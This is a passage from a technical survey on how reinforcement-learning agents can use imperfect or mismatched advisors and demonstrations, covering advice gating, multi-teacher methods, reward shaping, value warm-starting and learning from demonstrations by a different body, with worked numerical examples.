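The last component corrects for actions that the learner didn't choose. The learner's updates assume that actions appear in its experience as often as its own policy would choose them. Suppose that in some state the advisor chooses an action 90% of the time and the learner would choose it 5% of the time. The action then appears 18 times too often, so the method gives each occurrence a weight of 1/18. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), on agents that drive in traffic, uses a similar ratio to limit the influence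 of samples that fit the learner's current policy badly. The drawback of such a correction is that the most surprising advice, which may be the most useful, has the least effect on each update.

Campbell and colleagues demonstrate the method in a small maze with a locked door that was not part of the advisor's training. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1, the discount is 0.99 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The advisor ignores the lock and values a cell ten steps from the goal at 0.90. Fetching the key makes the trip 40 steps long, so the cell is really worth 0.67. The difference of 0.23 exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the learner has to find the key without advice. After it unlocks the door, the goal is ten steps away, both values are 0.90, and the advice resumes.

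These figures assume that the learner already knows how to reach the goal. A beginner that rarely gets there collects low returns everywhere, including beyond the open door, where the old advice is sound. The copy's values may then fall well below the original's and block good advice when the learner most needs it. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, raises the objection that a difference between the two value functions may come from poor estimates rather than from a difference between the tasks.

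In the larger experiment, Campbell and colleagues took an advisor trained on one Atari game and used it in ten target games, with four runs for each. Their method improved on learning from scratch in nine of the ten. Its worst result was a 10% loss, compared with 90% for full fine-tuning, in which the learner starts as a copy of the advisor's network and keeps training all of it. But the method's median gain was only 4.6%, below the 5.4% from plain advice that decays over time without any test.

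The nine gains are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers reported the best of up to three thresholds for each game. If advice made no difference and they tried three thresholds every time, the best of the three would still beat the unadvised learner in about three games out of four, since each of the four scores would be equally likely to be the highest. Nine or more gains in ten games would then occur about a quarter of the time. The gap between losing 10% and losing 90% is much too large to be explained by choosing the best threshold. The results therefore support advising as a safer way to reuse an agent than copying its whole network, but they give little reason to think that the test on values improves a typical result.

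### Why similar value isn't enough

The test compares the value of a state in two tasks, while the definition of beneficial advice compares two actions in one task, so they can give different results. In Taylor and Stone's corridor, the reward moves from the northern end to the southern. If the two arms are equally long, the junction has the same value in both tasks for an agent that knows where to go. A learner that has found the southern reward therefore passes the test at the junction, and the advisor tells it to turn north, away from the reward.

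If the learner follows the bad suggestion, its returns fall, the copied value falls with them, and the advice stops. Once the learner recovers, the values match again and the advice resumes. This cycle eventually ends because the advice decays, but until then the bad suggestion passes the test whenever the learner is doing well without it.

The test can also reject good advice. If the new task doubles every reward, every value doubles too, but the best action in each state stays the same. A threshold suited to the old scale would then reject the advisor's advice in all the states that matter.

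The learner has to estimate whether the advised action has a higher value in the target than the action it would otherwise take. It can do this only after trying both actions or encountering similar situations. Early in training it usually hasn't, which is why it needed an advisor.

### Advice only in familiar states

Deng and colleagues leave values out of the decision and ask how familiar the state is to the advisor. Their advisor is a neural network that gives each available action a raw score $f_i(s)$ and then converts the scores into probabilities. They measure familiarity by

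$$\phi(s) = T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(s)/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant that sets how much the largest score dominates. The probabilities alone would lose information. With $T=1$, raw scores of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as scores of 2 and 0, about 88% and 12%, but $\phi$ is 10.1 in one case and 2.1 in the other. Deng and colleagues argue that, as training nears its end, updates tend to raise $\phi$ in the states the agent visits. The advisor speaks only where $\phi$ exceeds a chosen quantile $q$ of its values in the advisor's own training. With $q = 0.5$, for example, the state has to score at least as high as the median training state.

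They also train the advisor to widen the gap between its scores for familiar and unfamiliar states, using states from random behaviour in the new environment. States drawn at random, without any knowledge of the new task, gave comparable results. An engineer who has only a finished advisor can use the unmodified score, which separates familiar from unfamiliar states less sharply.

In one test, the advisor trained in a four-room maze where the goal was always in the upper-left room. In the new task, the goal could also be in the lower-right room. Deng and colleagues ran the experiment ten times at each of four levels of advisor proficiency. The gains below are relative to learning from scratch.

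| Advisor's proficiency | Advice in familiar states, $q=0.5$ | Decaying advice in all states | Imitating the advisor's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 46.1% | 6.1% | 17.5% |
| 70% | 31.2% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 45% | 14.3% | 13.9% | 21.5% |
| 15% | 12.8% | 12.5% | 22.9% |

Advice used only in selected states helped more as the advisor's skill increased, but advice used in all states helped least when it came from the most skilled advisor. This is probably because the skilled advisor is more specialised, so it heads more consistently for the wrong room. With weak advisors, selecting states made almost no difference, and imitation with a gradually shrinking weight worked better. Fine-tuning a copy of the advisor was worse than training from scratch at every level of advisor skill.

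A second maze also had a locked door, and the advisor had trained in rooms without doors. States scored lower before the learner had the key than after, even though the door was visible in both cases. Counting the advisor's earlier visits couldn't have distinguished the two kinds of state, because the advisor had never visited either.

The method had to be less selective when the tasks had little in common. In Overcooked, a game about preparing soups, the researchers changed both the recipes and the ingredients in the kitchen. Almost every state then looked unfamiliar, and an advisor with $q=0.5$ would have given almost no advice. They lowered $q$ to 0.2, and the advice was useful again. But an engineer has to know when a low threshold is appropriate, and it lets in more bad advice if the advisor's scores don't separate the states well.

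Familiarity also can't show that a familiar state now calls for a different action. Deng and colleagues assume that both tasks have the same dynamics and rewards and differ only in where they start. They also assume that the learner's observations include everything that determines the right behaviour. The corridor breaks the assumption of shared rewards, and ice on the ledge breaks the assumption of shared dynamics. In both cases the state would be familiar to the advisor, but it would confidently give bad advice.

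For language models, the selection can be made word by word. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) examines learners that imitate a teacher model on one kind of task and then do worse on another. In the main case, training on the household chores of ALFWorld lowers performance on $\tau^2$, a benchmark for agents. The researchers attribute this mainly to the learner copying the teacher's surface habits for the first task. To fix this, they compare the teacher before and after its own trial-and-error training. If that training made a word in the learner's answer more likely, they take this as a sign of general skill and keep the teacher's feedback on the word. The method needs the teacher's earlier version, which someone who borrows a finished model may not have.

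### When the reward has changed

If the advisor and learner have different goals, the advisor might adapt its own reward function instead of withholding advice. In *Adaptive Action Advising with Different Rewards*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the advisor observe the learner, collect data from it and use this approach. They report higher returns and faster learning in a gridworld, an Atari skiing game and Pac-Man.

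In the corridor, an advisor that sees a learner rewarded at the southern end has enough information to change its advice at the junction. It already knows how to walk down the corridor, so it can use this one observation throughout the maze, whereas a learner that updates its values step by step may need many more trips. An adaptive advisor therefore has an advantage here over one that only decides when to give advice.

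But the advisor's new information all comes from the learner. If the learner follows the old advice to the northern end every time, neither of them will find the southern reward. So the learner has to keep exploring against the advice for a while, and a rarer reward takes more exploration to find. A change in dynamics needs a different correction, since an advisor with an accurate reward may still recommend a ledge that the learner can't cross.

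### Several imperfect advisors

A learner with several advisors can also compare their advice. *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor, 2016) combines the advice by majority vote in each state. The learner follows the combined advice with a probability that shrinks each round, and otherwise follows its own policy, which it recalculates from all its experience so far.

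Like averaging, voting helps only when the advisors make different mistakes. If nine advisors each choose correctly between two actions 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all nine learned in the northern corridor, they all choose the same wrong action at the junction, and voting can't correct it.

Zhan and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always acting optimally. Let $\rho$ be the advisor's regret divided by the regret of the learner's own algorithm. Their upper bound for the advised learner is the usual bound for the unadvised algorithm multiplied by

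$$1 - \beta + \rho\beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the smallest probability, over all rounds, of following the advisor. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a perfect advisor ($\rho = 0$) halves the bound, and an advisor with $\rho = 3$ doubles it. Zhan and colleagues conclude that good advisors help and bad ones hurt. The bound supports the first claim better than the second, since a larger upper bound on the loss doesn't prove a larger loss.

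The bound is also much weaker with the decaying advice they recommend. In their experiments, the probability of following the advisor halved in each of ten rounds, so $\beta$ was about 0.001 and even a perfect advisor would improve the bound by only 0.1%. Learners with perfect advisors nevertheless matched the optimal policy from the start on a gridworld and two other small problems. Learners whose advisors chose at random, or always picked the worst action, did worse than an unadvised learner but could still reach optimal behaviour.

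The change in the ratio $\rho$ over time makes a clearer case for decay than the bound does. An advisor that never improves loses a roughly constant amount per step, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$, while a good learning algorithm's regret grows more like $\sqrt{T}$. An advisor that is only slightly wrong can therefore be worth following at first but not indefinitely. For example, if the advisor loses 0.01 per step and the learner's regret is $2\sqrt{T}$, the advisor has lower regret for the first 40,000 steps and higher regret after that.

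Zhan and colleagues also give a condition for negative transfer. Written out, it compares how much reward the source policy loses when it moves to the target with the difference between each policy's reward in its own task. The source policy's reward in its own task appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{target}}(\pi_{\text{source}}) < \mathcal{R}_{\text{target}}(\pi_{\text{target}})$$

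So the source policy has to earn less reward in the target task than the policy learned there. Checking this usually means running the advisor in the new task, which Zhan and colleagues acknowledge is resource-intensive. The condition also compares the two policies, whereas negative transfer as defined earlier concerns the effect on the learner. Torrey and Taylor's advisors, which scored 2,600 points, meet the condition when compared with agents that reach 3,800, yet they made those agents learn faster.

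A learner may do better by choosing among advisors than by letting them vote. *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses rules that shift weight towards advisors with better results, and proves that regret typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ for $K$ advisors. Going from 10 advisors to 100 raises this by only about 41%, so adding advisors of doubtful quality does little harm. Regret still grows more slowly than $T$ when the value estimates are biased. But regret here is the shortfall against policies built from the available advisors. If they all turn north at the junction, a learner that only combines them can satisfy the guarantee and never find the reward.

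A learner that chooses among advisors by their results needs those results to be comparable. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) trained five advisors to reach the same corner of a grid, each with its own reward scale. The learner consulted whichever advisor had the highest running total of reward, and 93% of the time it chose the one they call conservative. That advisor's scale gave 5 for reaching the goal and subtracted 0.05 per step, while another gave 100 and subtracted 0.1. Mesto and Cruz interpret this as a preference for consistent advisors over highly rewarded ones, driven by penalties during early failures.

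The reward scales don't support that explanation very well. Another advisor's scale gave 10 for reaching the goal and subtracted only 0.01 per step, so any path to the goal scores higher on it than on the conservative scale. The selection rule may explain more. An advisor that the learner has never consulted keeps a total of zero, so the first one to build up a clearly positive total can keep being chosen whether or not it is the best. The learner would avoid both problems if it compared averages, measured by its own reward, and sometimes tested the other advisors.

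In a separate experiment, Mesto and Cruz moved the goal every ten episodes and had the learner consult the advisor trained on the current goal. This worked well only when the advisor was available at least 60% of the time and right at least 60% of the time. Wrong advice was always the action with the lowest value in the advisor's own estimates, so these figures describe a harsh case and shouldn't be read as general limits.

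Some advisors judge behaviour without suggesting any. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026), several sources compare pairs of attempts and state which is better. The theory allows their judgements to deviate from an ideal judge's in ways that depend on past events, and limits only the total deviation. This assumption describes a mismatched advisor better than random error does, but a user still needs some idea of the size of the total deviation.

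### When to ask

The learner can also decide when advice would be useful, since it knows more than the advisor about what it has tried. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) considers an advisor that may arrive after training has begun. By then, a learner that asks only in unvisited states may have few of them left, even if it handles the visited ones badly. The method therefore judges novelty by where the learner has received advice, so a state it has often visited without advice still counts as new.

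In *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a learner that uses its own uncertainty to decide when to ask can be confidently wrong, especially early on, while one that uses only novelty wastes advice in states where it already acts well. Their method trains a separate network on the learner's experience to represent states, and decides whether to ask by comparing the current state with earlier ones. A second network learns to imitate past advice so that the learner can reuse it, and the learner gets a bonus reward for doing so. They report faster learning than earlier methods in a gridworld, a lunar-landing game and six Atari games. But these methods assume an expert advisor. If the advisor is mismatched, the second network would repeat its bad suggestions without using up any of the advice budget,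 and the bonus would reward the learner for following them.

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, attach a penalty to each question the learner asks. The advisors are language models, and the learner follows instructions to move through small grids. Before asking, the learner predicts the possible answers, works out what it would do after each, and estimates how much its return would improve. It asks only if a cautious estimate of that gain exceeds the penalty. A separate check decides whether to carry out the suggested action, because an answer can be useful even if the learner shouldn't follow it.

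On both tasks, asking at every step was significantly worse than never asking. On one task, the selective learner improved the return by about 0.03 over 20 runs, asking about 80 questions instead of 3,400. On the other, it asked around 60 questions and gained nothing. Shihab and colleagues also tested a learner that asked the same number of questions early on, and found no significant difference from their method in any comparison. Most of the benefit seems to have come from asking rarely. In the Atari games, too, a simple schedule did about as well as a method designed to find the right states.

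It is often easier to judge advice after trying it. In *When and What to Teach* (2026), an agent that carries out tasks on websites first tries each one alone. The system may use part of a limited budget on a stronger model only if the agent fails. The stronger model then attempts the same task from the beginning, and if it succeeds, the system pairs its attempt with the learner's failed one for training. An advisor that is wrong for the task will usually fail too, in which case its attempt isn't used as an example to copy. The method requires recognising success and starting again after a failure, which is easier for an agent on a website than for one crossing a physical ledge.

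## How can a learner do better than a poor advisor?

A learner that only imitates rarely does much better than its advisor, because it copies the advisor's mistakes along with its skills. To do better, it needs other evidence about which actions are good, such as rewards or a ranking of demonstrations. With that evidence, even an advisor that usually fails can be useful if it handles part of the task well.

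### Sorting good demonstrations from bad

The simplest approach is to keep the episodes that ended in success and discard the rest. This works when success depends on skill, but it can mislead when success depends on luck. If the walker that slips on 3% of its steps keeps only its successful crossings, it discards the failures that were evidence against the advice. The ledge then looks better than the detour by 10, although on average it is worse by 3.8.

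A learner can instead keep every demonstration and give each recorded action a weight $w_i$. It then minimises

$$-\sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

so actions with larger weights have more influence. Suppose that 60% of the demonstrations turn the wrong way at a junction. An unweighted clone also turns the wrong way 60% of the time. If wrong turns have a weight of 0.2 and right turns a weight of 1, the clone turns the right way about 77% of the time.

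The weights are hard to find. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) trains a model to score demonstrations and tests it on recordings from an early and a final version of the same agent. At least half of the recordings were suboptimal, which put methods that assume mostly good demonstrations at a disadvantage. But the learner earned less reward when the scoring model classified demonstrations less accurately. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) takes its weights from a value model trained using retries, so it can give a brief mistake less weight and still use the rest of the demonstration. Neither kind of score measures whether the learner's body can perform the motion.

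Nothing in a weighted clone's training favours an action that nobody demonstrated. Learning a goal from ranked demonstrations removes this limit. T-REX, a method from 2019, fits a reward function to pairs of demonstrations so that the better one in each pair tends to get the higher total reward. If three walkers take 40, 30 and 20 steps and a person ranks fewer steps higher, the method may learn a penalty for each step. A learner that optimises this reward could then find a 15-step route that none of the walkers took. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) explains that D-REX produces the rankings automatically by adding noise to a cloned policy.

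The inferred reward can be badly wrong outside the range of the demonstrations. If all three walkers were sure-footed, the learner could infer from their ranking that steps lower the reward, but it would learn little about falls. Other researchers combined demonstrations with human preferences in Atari games, and the developers of the language model InstructGPT later trained it with demonstrations and rankings. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that needs no human ranking. The learner ranks its own attempts by the task's reward, fits a more detailed reward to that ranking, and alternates between updating the reward and the policy.

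### An advisor written by a language model

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 write advisors as short programs. Each program picks an action by checking conditions, such as whether a key is directly ahead. The researchers watched the programs run and described any failures to the model so it could correct them. The simplest task needed no corrections, and the longest needed about six. When the programs had only the learner's limited view of the grid, some walked in circles or alternated between the same few actions.

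The learner was a DQN agent in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and it received a reward only for completing the task. In the first method, it trained its action values on the advisor's successful episodes before it started to act. During its own training, it took a random action with probability $\epsilon/2$, the advisor's action with probability $\epsilon/2$, and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. Over the first fifth of this training, $\epsilon$ fell from 0.5 to 0.05, so the share of advised actions fell from 25% to 2.5%.

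With good advice, this sped up early learning on all four tasks, and it helped most on the three that involved keys and doors. But the initial training covers only actions that the advisor took, so the learner tends to repeat the advisor's mistakes. Kadkol and Wong's second method, *value warm-starting*, teaches the learner which states are promising without teaching it which actions to take:

1. The advisor plays 200 episodes, and the researchers keep all of them, including the failures.
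2. A neural network learns to imitate the advisor using only what the learner can see. The advisor in this method sees the whole grid, so its own behaviour would be a poor guide to what the learner can achieve.
3. This clone plays another 200 episodes. A second network learns to predict $V(o)$, the discounted reward that followed each observation $o$.
4. The learner begins with $Q(o,a) = V(o)$ for every action $a$.

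The learner starts with no preference among actions but can learn one quickly. Suppose one action leads to a place with a predicted value of 0.8 and another leads to a place with a predicted value of 0.6. With a discount of 0.99, trying each action once gives the learner targets of 0.79 and 0.59. Without the warm start, both targets would stay near zero until the reward from the end of a successful episode had propagated back to those places.

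These predictions also come from episodes in the learner's own world. If the clone kept falling off a ledge, the ledge would get a low value even if the advisor could cross it safely.

Kadkol and Wong tested the method on a task with eight sub-skills: finding the key, picking it up, going to the door, opening it, going to a place to drop the key, dropping it, finding the box and picking up the box. They started with an advisor that did all eight well, then replaced one or two of its sub-skills with random actions. They chose these from a set of five, which gave five advisors missing one sub-skill and ten missing two. An unaided learner scored close to zero throughout. The table shows results for four of the advisors missing one sub-skill, averaged over five runs.

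| Sub-skill replaced by random actions | Advisor's own return | Learner's return after value warm-starting |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | 0.88 | About 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Picking up the key | 0.88 | About 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Going to the door | 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | 0.2 | Similar, but only near the end of training |

When their advisors lacked two sub-skills, most learners reached a high return within 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest learner's return levelled off at about 0.6. Its advisor acted randomly when it should have gone to the door or looked for the box.

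Copying the same advisors' actions went much worse. With one sub-skill missing, most learners began with high returns but fell to almost zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. By 2 million steps they had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7. Kadkol and Wong attribute the drop to new updates overwriting the copied behaviour before the learner found a way to make up for the missing sub-skill. After value warm-starting, learners began near zero and improved without a collapse.

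The difference is large, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from starting without a preference, because the two methods also differ in whether they keep failed episodes and in how they calculate values. A learner that received advice during training but had no warm start would have been a useful comparison.

The missing sub-skills are also easier to overcome than a consistent error, because random actions near a door will open it sooner or later.

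### Adjusting trust in each state

Centa and Preux (2023), in *Soft Action Priors*, tested advisors that were consistently wrong in a few states. Their method treats the advisor's policy $\pi_0$ as a *prior*, a starting guess about which actions are good, and learns a weight $\omega(s)$ between 0 and 1 for each state. Introspective Action Advising allows or blocks advice in a state, but this method can also trust it partly. In the main version, the learner adds to its reward at each step the term

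$$B_t = \omega(s_{t+1}) \log \pi_0(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})$$

This term can't be positive, so it penalizes the learner for departing from the advice. At full weight, the learner loses about 0.1 for an action the advisor gives a 90% probability, and 4.6 for one it gives 1%. A second term, scaled by the same kind of weight, pushes the learner's policy directly towards the advisor's probabilities.

The method adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

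$$\left[V(s_t) - r_t - \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - \omega(s_{t+1}) \log \pi_0(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\right]^2$$

The first three terms give the error in the learner's value estimate without the penalty, and the weight is chosen so that the penalty accounts for as much of this error as possible. Where the learner keeps taking actions to which the advisor assigns low probability, the logarithm is large, so a small weight is enough to account for the same error. The learner therefore tends to rely less on the advisor in those states.

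In the main experiment, Centa and Preux generated 1,000 grid worlds and trained an expert in each. They then made each expert favour its worst actions in 3, 5 or 10 states, usually close to the best route. Three bad states, roughly 2% of the about 130 that the experts encountered during training, were enough to make learners with fixed weights do worse than learners with no advisor, while learners with adjustable weights still did better. With an undamaged expert, all the methods performed about equally well.

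The weights started at 0.5. When the advice was bad in three states, the weights later averaged 0.30 in those states and 0.43 elsewhere, so the learner reduced the influence of the bad advice but was far from ignoring it. Learners with adjustable weights beat unadvised learners in four of five simulated robot tasks, while learners with fixed weights made no progress in two. The best speed for adjusting the weights varied between robots, so a user would have to find it by experiment.

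### Letting the advice fade

A learner can also leave its reward alone and use advice only to decide which actions to try. Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, developed such a method, ADMIRAL, for several agents that learn at the same time. Each agent follows its advisor with probability $\epsilon'$, acts randomly with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise takes the action it values most. Both probabilities shrink steadily. Agent $j$ updates its values by

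$$Q^j(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^j(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\left[r^j + \gamma\, Q^j(s',\mathbf{a}')\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ lists all the agents' current actions, $\mathbf{a}'$ lists their next actions, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Early in training, the agent's own next action is often an advised one, so its values are learned as if the advice will continue. As the advice fades, the values come to reflect what the agent does by itself.

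Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues prove that the agents' learned values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. This holds however bad the advisor is, as long as its influence fades to zero and the agents keep trying every action in every state. The proof also needs a strong condition on the equilibria at every stage of the game. Under these conditions, bad advice does no permanent harm. The theorem doesn't show that good advice helps, because it also covers agents without advisors.

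How much to trust the advisor at first is a separate choice. The researchers run a trial phase and set

$$\epsilon'_0 = \frac{C - C_{\text{random}}}{C_{\max} - C_{\text{random}}}$$

where $C$ is the total reward with the advisor, $C_{\text{random}}$ the total with random advice, and $C_{\max}$ the highest total possible. In a small maze, one advisor led to a total of 1,700, compared with 930 for random advice and a maximum of 3,800. The formula gives 0.27, which they rounded up to 0.3.

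The main test of advisor quality used Pommerman, a game in which players try to trap each other with bombs. ADMIRAL agents played 100,000 games against an opponent that learned without advice, and the advice they received faded out over the first 50,000. Agents with the best of four advisors did better the more advice they took at the start. Agents with an advisor that acted randomly lost at first and then recovered, but they recovered more slowly the more they relied on it. An agent that relied on it most heavily still trailed its opponent in total reward after 300,000 games.

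In another game, eight pursuers hunted 30 evaders. Their advisor was a DQN agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the ADMIRAL agents eventually outperformed it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Level Actor-Critic Using Multiple Teachers*, replace the fixed schedule with a second policy that chooses in each state whether to follow one of several advisors or the learner's own policy. Both policies learn from the task's reward, so reliance on the advisors can decline faster in some states than in others.

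### How a small bonus can change the goal

In the Kangaroo example, an agent advised to go up ladders learned to climb down so that it could climb up again. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* uses advice to change the learner's value estimates, requiring an advised action to be worth at least a small margin $\delta$ more than any other action in the same state.

Suppose that $\delta$ is 0.05, the discount is 0.99, and all positions on a ladder look the same to the agent. Moving down a rung leaves the agent on the ladder, so this move is worth 0.99 times the value of going up. Going up must then be worth 0.05 more than that. Repeated updates raise its value until

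$$Q_{\text{up}} = 0.99\,Q_{\text{up}} + 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad Q_{\text{up}} = 5$$

If the goal is worth only 1, an agent that has reached the top will climb back onto the ladder, because it values that move at 4.95. The margin of 0.05 has led to an error of at least 4.

The paper's measurements are less dramatic than this story. The researchers checked each agent's behaviour against three rules that GPT-5 wrote for the simplified game. Agents with only the advice, only extra rewards, or neither followed all three rules. Agents with both followed two.

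Extra rewards, known as *reward shaping*, can cause a similar loop. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, recall a simulated cyclist that should have ridden towards a goal but rode in circles to collect the same bonus repeatedly. Shaping avoids this if the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ has the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

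where the *potential* $\Phi$ is a fixed, bounded number for each state, and zero wherever an episode ends. When the learner adds up the discounted bonuses, all the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's return from the starting state $s_0$ changes by this same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

For example, suppose the foot of a ladder has a potential of 0 and the first rung has a potential of 0.1. With a discount of 0.99, climbing to the rung earns 0.099. Stepping back down loses 0.1, which is also worth 0.099 after one step of discounting, so the loop earns nothing. A flat bonus of 0.1 for every upward move, with no loss for moving down, would make repeating the loop forever worth about 5.

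This guarantee is easy to lose. Dynamic potential-based advice learns a potential during training from any kind of advice, and its inventors claimed that it left the best policy unchanged as long as the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found that the method can favour the wrong action, because the potential depends on the action as well as the state, and the resulting distortion depends on the potential's current value rather than its starting value. A correction restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning.

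One alternative is to let the advice bias only the learner's choice of actions, not its reward, and to shrink that bias to zero over time. In experiments, learners using this method still found the best policy when the advice was misleading, and learned faster when it was useful. ADMIRAL follows the same principle. Soft action priors do not, because nothing forces their penalty to disappear, so the learner may settle on a policy that is best for the altered reward but not for the task.

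### Advice reused in the wrong place

Errors can also spread when a learner stores advice for later. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* compares ways of storing it. In the four-legged Ant task, the learner never reused advice stored for exact states, because it never returned to the same state. When similar states were grouped, it reused advice about 142,000 times, but there were only two groups, so very different postures could share the same advice.

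The researchers' own method uses a neural network to turn the last 16 states into a list of numbers. It then finds stored cases with similar lists and, when actions are continuous, averages the advice from the five closest. This improved early learning in all four tasks. But in the pendulum-balancing task, inappropriate advice seems to have lowered rewards later in training. In the Ant task, a looser definition of similarity helped at first but later kept the learner from settling on good behaviour.

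The advisor in these runs had an accuracy setting of 100%, so the likely problem was the reuse of its advice. Near the balance point, a push of +0.2 may be right in one state and −0.2 in another that looks almost the same, and averaging them gives a push of zero, which corrects neither state.

Storing advice can also turn random errors into systematic ones. If an advisor makes independent mistakes 10% of the time, a learner that gets bad advice will probably get a better answer by asking again, but one that stores the advice may repeat the mistake every time the situation recurs. Combining several stored answers reduces this risk, but the method was still sensitive to the mistakes of an advisor with 90% accuracy. The network looks for similar situations and doesn't check whether the advice worked. The researchers had also made stored advice fade more slowly, which gave bad matches more time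 to do harm.

### A true reward and room for mistakes

A learner that corrects its advisor by trial and error needs a reward that counts everything that matters. Suppose the reward for crossing the gorge penalizes steps but not falls. A cautious advisor recommends the detour, but the learner discovers that the ledge brings more reward, so it abandons good advice and learns to take the more dangerous route.

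The learner also needs to survive its mistakes. If the clumsy walker used value warm-starting with an advisor that always takes the ledge, it would fall more than 50 times in the 400 episodes before its own training. At the start of that training, a quarter of its steps would be random. The experiments with ADMIRAL, soft action priors and value warm-starting all took place in games or simulators, where an agent that falls can start again.

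## Can a robot learn from demonstrations by a different body?

The demonstrations available to a robot often come from a different body. A laboratory may have years of recordings from an arm with seven joints and then buy an arm with only three. Recordings of people, whose bodies differ from any robot's, are even more plentiful.

### Copying states instead of actions

An action is a command to a particular body. A seven-jointed arm takes seven motor commands at each step, and a three-jointed arm can't use four of them. Even when two arms have the same joints, the same torque moves the heavier one less. *Demo-JEPA* (2026) therefore treats a demonstration as evidence of which states the demonstrator was trying to reach, and lets the learner find its own actions for reaching them.

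*Imitation from observation* discards the actions and keeps only pairs of successive states, $(s_t, s_{t+1})$. Both bodies need to share a description of the state, such as the position of the gripper. In one common method, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a pair came from the demonstrations and not from the learner. The learner then practises by trial and error with the reward

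$$r_t = -\log\big(1 - D(s_t, s_{t+1})\big)$$

A pair with $D = 0.9$ gets a reward of 2.3, while a pair with $D = 0.1$ gets 0.1. The learner can therefore improve without knowing which commands the demonstrator used.

But the learner may be unable to make some of the changes of state it sees. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, notes that a difference in torque limits or friction may leave it with no action that leads to the demonstrated next state. Formally, a transition is feasible if

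$$\exists\, a \in A: \quad p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a) > 0$$

where $A$ and $p$ are the learner's own actions and dynamics. A demonstration is feasible if all its transitions are. A learner rewarded for matching an infeasible demonstration will get as close to it as it can, which may be worse than ignoring it. For example, an arm that can't swing around a stack of books may run into them.

### Replaying a demonstration

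Checking the definition directly would mean searching through every possible action at every step. Cao and Sadigh, whose feasibility score came up in the first section, use an *inverse dynamics model* instead. This is a network that takes two states and outputs the action that leads from the first to the second. Cao and Sadigh apply it as follows:

1. The learner moves at random in a simulator, and the model learns to predict each action from the states before and after it.
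2. The learner starts in the first state of a demonstration.
3. At each step, the model receives the learner's current state and the demonstration's next state, and the learner carries out the action it outputs.
4. The researchers compute the average distance $d$ between corresponding states on the two paths.

If a transition is infeasible, the model should output the action that comes closest. The feasibility score then depends on two limits:

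$$w_f = \begin{cases} 1 & d < d_{\min} \\[2pt] \dfrac{d_{\max} - d}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}} & d_{\min} \le d \le d_{\max} \\[6pt] 0 & d > d_{\max} \end{cases}$$

With limits of 0.1 and 0.5, a distance of 0.2 gives a score of $(0.5 - 0.2)/(0.5 - 0.1) = 0.75$. A gradual score keeps demonstrations that the learner can almost reproduce and may still learn from.

The lower limit allows for the model's errors, which build up along the path even when a demonstration is feasible. Cao and Sadigh set it to the smallest distance they find when the learner replays its own random motions. For the upper limit, they replay those motions, nudge the state at every step, and take the largest distance. The user chooses the size of the nudge, and if it is too large, infeasible demonstrations get positive scores.

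### Adding a score for quality

A demonstration can be feasible for the learner's body and still be poor, as random flailing is, so the method also has to account for quality. Cao and Sadigh assume that the learner knows each demonstration's return but not the reward function.

Raw returns would be misleading because some starting points are harder than others. Suppose a car loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. A perfect drive from 50 steps away loses 50 points, while a clumsy one from 5 steps away might lose 10. If the learner preferred the higher return, it would see few examples of how to drive from far away. Cao and Sadigh therefore compare each return $\eta$ with $\eta^*$, the best return among demonstrations that start nearby and have a feasibility score above zero:

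$$w_o = \exp\left(-\frac{(\eta - \eta^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 100$, a demonstration 100 points below the best scores 0.61, and one 300 points below scores 0.01. The comparison leaves out infeasible demonstrations because one that the learner can't perform would lower the scores of all those it can. The comparison can still be wrong when two nearby starting points are on opposite sides of a wall.

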